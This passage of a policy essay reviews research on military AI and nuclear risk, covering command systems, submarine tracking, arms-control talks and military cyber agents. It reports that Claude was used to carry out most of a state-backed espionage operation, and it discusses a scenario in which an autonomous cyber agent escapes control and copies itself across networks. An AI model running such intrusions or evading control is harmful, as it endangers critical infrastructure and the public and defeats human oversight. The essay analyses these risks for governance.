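They also wrote that there was no evidence of states systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. That claim now looks out of date, though it isn't clearly false on a strict reading of "systematically" and "weapons". In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The purpose was espionage, and Claude carried out most of the operation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that Anthropic published further evidence in September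 2026 of states and other groups trying to use advanced AI for cyber, influence and military activities. None of this shows that anyone has used AI to attack NC3, but such an attack might remain secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weakly reassuring.

### Finding the submarines

AI could also weaken strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile launchers provide this capability because they are hard to find. If AI made them easier to track, either side could be tempted to strike first.

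This is the chapter's clearest case of intentional escalation, but mistakes could contribute too. A government could wrongly conclude from faulty tracking data that it had found every submarine. Maas and colleagues also worry that states competing for an advantage will neglect safety and adopt unreliable AI, a problem former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig called "technology roulette".

Shanahan considers widespread AI tracking of nuclear forces especially destabilising, and thinks combining it with automated launch decisions would be even worse. But ChinaTalk treats AI that makes the oceans transparent as a future capability. An attacker would also need to find every submarine, since a single survivor could destroy many cities. The chapter discusses the shortage of training images only as a problem for automated targeting, but it should also make mobile launchers harder to track. Even imperfect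 tracking could cause a crisis, though, if a government's enemy believes it works.

### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

Maas and colleagues mention early warning as a military use of AI, but say very little about how AI could help prevent a nuclear war. Agahi describes several possibilities. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also check sensor readings for unusual patterns that indicate a fault, which would be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

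AI might also help leaders to use their time better. A US president who learned of an incoming attack might have only a few minutes to choose a response. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that an AI tool could help the president to compare the likely military and civilian damage of different options in that time. The tool should therefore be compared with a rushed human decision, not an ideal one. But a tool that makes a limited nuclear strike look precise could also make such a strike easier to order.

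How much an AI filter for false alarms would help depends on how people respond to it. Suppose that 100 false alarms a year reach senior officers and that AI removes 90 of them. The danger falls by 90% if officers are no more likely to believe the remaining ten, but it doesn't fall at all if they are ten times as likely to believe an alarm that the AI has approved. Automation bias could therefore cancel the benefit of a good filter, though in this example it would have to be very strong. A filter could also dismiss a real attack, and Agahi points out that AI may not account for the political context that helps humans judge whether a launch is a threat.

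Shanahan acknowledges that AI could improve early warning, arms control verification and warhead safety. He still thinks the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. That seems right for uses that carry those risks, but it isn't a good reason to reject software that detects a broken sensor. The chapter's six pathways cover only ways AI could increase the danger, so they cannot establish that it does so overall.

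### What determines the size of the risk?

Maas and colleagues identify six factors but do not say how much weight each deserves. The first is force posture, because weapons ready for immediate use leave less time to catch an error. The second is the design and age of NC3, since new AI may work badly with old and brittle equipment. The United States is modernising its NC3, which could remove some of that equipment but also gives it an opportunity to add AI. The third is how well NC3 can withstand cyberattacks, since even extensive testing cannot find every flaw, and how vulnerable governments believe it to be.

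The fourth factor is whether governments deploy AI too early. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, which would leave time for agreements. This matches Scharre and Depp's account of nuclear operations, but the war against Iran showed that the US military already relies heavily on AI in other areas.

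Dialogue and arms control, the fifth factor, have clearly deteriorated since the chapter appeared. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement on a final document.

The last factor is luck, together with normal accidents, which no design can fully prevent. Luck also makes it hard to learn from experience, because a dangerous system can operate for decades without causing a war.

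## Why put military AI on the agenda of catastrophic-risk research and governance?

When Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke wrote their chapter, armed forces were already buying AI, many of them without clear safety standards. Few of the states developing military AI had agreed on firm limits or on confidence-building measures, which are arrangements such as hotlines and notifications that rivals use to reassure each other. They therefore end the chapter with requests to the researchers who could help.

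Maas and colleagues argue that defence scholars should study whether military AI is reliable, including whether it works in conditions its developers did not foresee, whether operators can find out why it produced a result, and whether an enemy can fool it with doctored inputs. These scholars should also work with the defence industry to draw red lines and clarify procurement. Nuclear experts should learn more about AI, study how it changes the risk of war, and ask how that might affect governments' reasons for keeping nuclear arsenals. AI and military experts should pay more attention to the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons. Although Maas and colleagues consider the present risk from autonomous weapons small, they want researchers to keep monitoring these weapons and find out how they might combine with other dangers.

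Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association describes one such combination, in which autonomous weapons attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke a nuclear response. He writes that India launched an attack of this kind during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but does not say which weapons it used or how autonomous they were.

The chapter mostly recommends subjects for research. Red lines and procurement come closest to policy, but Maas and colleagues do not say where a red line should lie, who would enforce it, or what a defence ministry should demand from its suppliers.

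### A ban or smaller steps?

In 2022, Christian Ruhl wrote Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, a guide to help philanthropic donors decide which work to fund. He raises many of the same concerns as the chapter, including rushed decisions, automation bias and accidents in complex systems. He adds that military competition could make later, more advanced AI less safe.

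Ruhl thinks donors have neglected these dangers because the largest organisations working on autonomous weapons focus on humanitarian questions, while the few people who study the strategic risks receive even less funding. He also thinks the most popular remedy, a treaty banning "killer robots", is harder to achieve than the alternatives. He would rather fund research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures between the states most likely to use such weapons, possibly starting with talks between two of them.

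Recent diplomacy supports his doubts about a treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them.

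They did not succeed. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. States spent most of a night settling on that verb. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol earlier in the week. By two in the morning on the last day, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia objected to the references to negotiating and to prohibitions, and both had been removed by half past three.

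Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and he blames the United States as well as Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short.

Løvold concludes that states which want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s and got a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three might still stigmatise the weapons and restrain other countries. It would do much less about the danger that most concerns Maas and colleagues, because the three own most of the world's nuclear weapons. Even an agreement in Geneva would probably not cover most uses of AI around nuclear forces, since an intelligence summary or an early-warning program is not an autonomous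 weapon.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have taken some of the smaller steps that Ruhl prefers. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

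ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the dialogue and the channel. The announcements are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Neither government defines an incident in the quoted passages, but a channel is most useful if both sides already know what they would report. If a warning system briefly mistook a satellite launch for an attack, that might be an incident the other side should hear about but a military would want to keep secret.

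After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version would still permit a lot of autonomy, because a drone that picks its own target is not a major military action. Udinmwen (2026) adds in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

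Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, but it is also vaguer. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Geneva conference ended with activists accusing the United States of helping to block stronger language on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if Washington wants a principle it can interpret for itself. The record is mildly encouraging for Ruhl's argument, since two rivals were able to reach agreement in a few months when 128 countries could not, though what the rivals agreed on was much less demanding.

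The wider group of nuclear-armed states has made less progress. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

### Could there be a taboo on nuclear AI?

Maas and colleagues ask whether the "nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons, could grow into a "nuclear-AI taboo". They trace the existing taboo partly to public accounts of what a nuclear war would do, such as Carl Sagan's campaign on nuclear winter. They are unsure whether that taboo will last, and they do not specify what the new one would forbid.

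The narrowest taboo would forbid letting AI authorise a nuclear launch. The statement by Biden and Xi is already a step towards this, and few governments seem to want automated launches anyway. A broader taboo would also cover AI in warning, intelligence and planning, where it could mislead a human who still has full authority over the weapons. This would address more of the danger but also rule out software that detects faulty sensors.

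It would also be hard to enforce. Everyone would know if a state broke the taboo on using nuclear weapons, whereas an outsider has little chance of noticing new software in a warning centre. Maas and colleagues find some hope in the fact that states and activists have limited blinding lasers, radiological weapons and the deliberate modification of the environment, often more successfully than people had expected. But armed forces would find it far harder to give up AI that helps them sort through intelligence than blinding lasers, which they could give up without losing much.

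### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle "necessary" but "insufficient". Governments have no agreed definition of it, no rules for applying it and no way to hold each other to account. The nuclear-armed states also have not held sustained discussions about how each plans to apply it.

Two states could both keep the promise that a human will make the decision, but in very different ways. One might give its president raw sensor data, independent analysts and time to question them, while another might provide a single AI-generated assessment, a short menu of responses and three minutes to decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for security agreements that turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards.

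Kimball suggests that the major nuclear powers start by formally committing, ideally in a binding agreement, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They could also hold technical talks about automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for example, prevent a program that detects missiles from changing the alert level of the forces that would retaliate.

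Firebreaks suit cases where software acts, but they wouldn't help if a president acted on a misleading summary. They also face the objection from normal accident theory that added safety devices can backfire, which is a reason to keep them simple. For example, leaving two computers unconnected is easier to understand than adding a second AI system to supervise the first.

Kimball also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. This would probably help more than firebreaks, because leaders who do not have to respond within minutes have time to discover that an AI system is wrong. But it would also require the most from governments. The United States, Russia and China are all upgrading their arsenals, and Kimball thinks that regulation is failing to keep pace.

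The Nuclear Threat Initiative favours fail-safe reviews, a remedy that requires no agreement with an adversary. In these reviews, independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for ways that accidents, mistakes or unauthorised people could cause a weapon to be used. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system behaves largely as its designers intended, that engineers can test it adequately, and that human judgement remains central to decisions. AI undermines these assumptions. Reviewers who take AI into account would have to find out where it is used, including in the intelligence and cyber operations that support nuclear forces.

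These reviews seem the most practical of the proposals, because a government that distrusts its rivals still has reason to prevent its own accidents. They would do less to reassure those rivals, since most findings would have to remain secret. A review also cannot fix a policy that creates the danger. For example, reviewers may find that leaders have too little time to check a warning, but only the leaders can decide to wait.

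Such reviews need people who understand both fields, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers them rare. In its view, most developers of the leading AI models know little about how nuclear forces work, and many people who run those forces or set nuclear policy understand little about advanced AI. Maas and colleagues had called for more exchange between the two groups, and there are signs of it. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued a joint appeal from Rome against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. That month Kimball also sat on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems with Jason Pruet of OpenAI and Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment. But appeals and panels are easy to arrange, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative still saw a lack of shared expertise two months later.

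### Military cyber agents

Nearly all of this work concerns nuclear forces or weapons with physical bodies. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI safety researchers and military ethicists have paid too little attention to military cyber agents, AI systems that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. In their view, AI safety researchers discuss losing control of a future superintelligence but are vague about how it would cause harm, while military ethicists concentrate on physical autonomous weapons, which eventually run out of fuel and ammunition.

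States have reasons to build AI agents that can attack infrastructure. Threatening to cut off an enemy's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful means of coercion. A small state that cannot afford nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an attack kills its leaders. Competition could then push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly. If an agent escaped control and copied itself across the world's networks, defenders would have to find every copy, and until they did, the remaining copies could keep attacking the infrastructure they were built to target.

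Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They considered independent decision-making in a real network the weakest part of the technology and acknowledged that an agent spread across many unreliable machines might run slowly. Critics could add that AI agents are too brittle to survive without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks use well-specified protocols, which software can read far more easily than a battlefield. They point out that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. The objection has weakened since they wrote, because Claude carried out most of the espionage operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

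It is much less clear that a cyber agent could kill a million people. Dubber and Lazar define catastrophe more loosely than the chapter does. Their definition includes, at its lower end, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people. They give no estimate of deaths from a cyber agent. The damage from the two worms was about one seven-hundredth of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic treated as a global catastrophe. For a million people to die, power and water would have to stay off in several regions, despite every effort at repair, long enough for people to die of thirst, cold, disease or lack of medical care.

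If that happened, it would meet the chapter's definition, but the chapter's analysis covers it less well. Maas and colleagues discuss cyberattacks on nuclear command, the hijacking of drone fleets, and terrorist drone attacks on civilian infrastructure. A state's cyber agent that cripples civilian infrastructure fits none of these categories. It would kill without nuclear weapons, so it also falls outside their main comparison between swarms and AI around nuclear forces. Their doubt that attacks on infrastructure could kill a million people still applies, but with less force, because a drone strikes one site while copies of an agent could attack utilities in many countries at once.

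Diplomacy looks even less promising for cyber weapons than for autonomous weapons. Dubber and Lazar note that cyber weapons are cheap and their use is easy to deny, and that a state cannot disclose the software flaws it exploits without making them useless. Code also leaks, as the US National Security Agency's hacking tools did after a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained them. Dubber and Lazar also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent.

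They would rather have governments refuse to hand such agents to proxy groups and invest in AI that can detect and disable them. Researchers could weigh the risks before they publish, and delay or restrict the release of models that can break into networks unaided. Utilities should divide their networks into segments and keep manual controls and paper records, so that staff can run a water plant by hand if they no longer trust its computers. Many security experts have recommended these precautions for years, but utilities have often put them off because of the cost. The precautions also protect against ordinary hackers, so they would be worth having even if nobody ever builds a military cyber agent.
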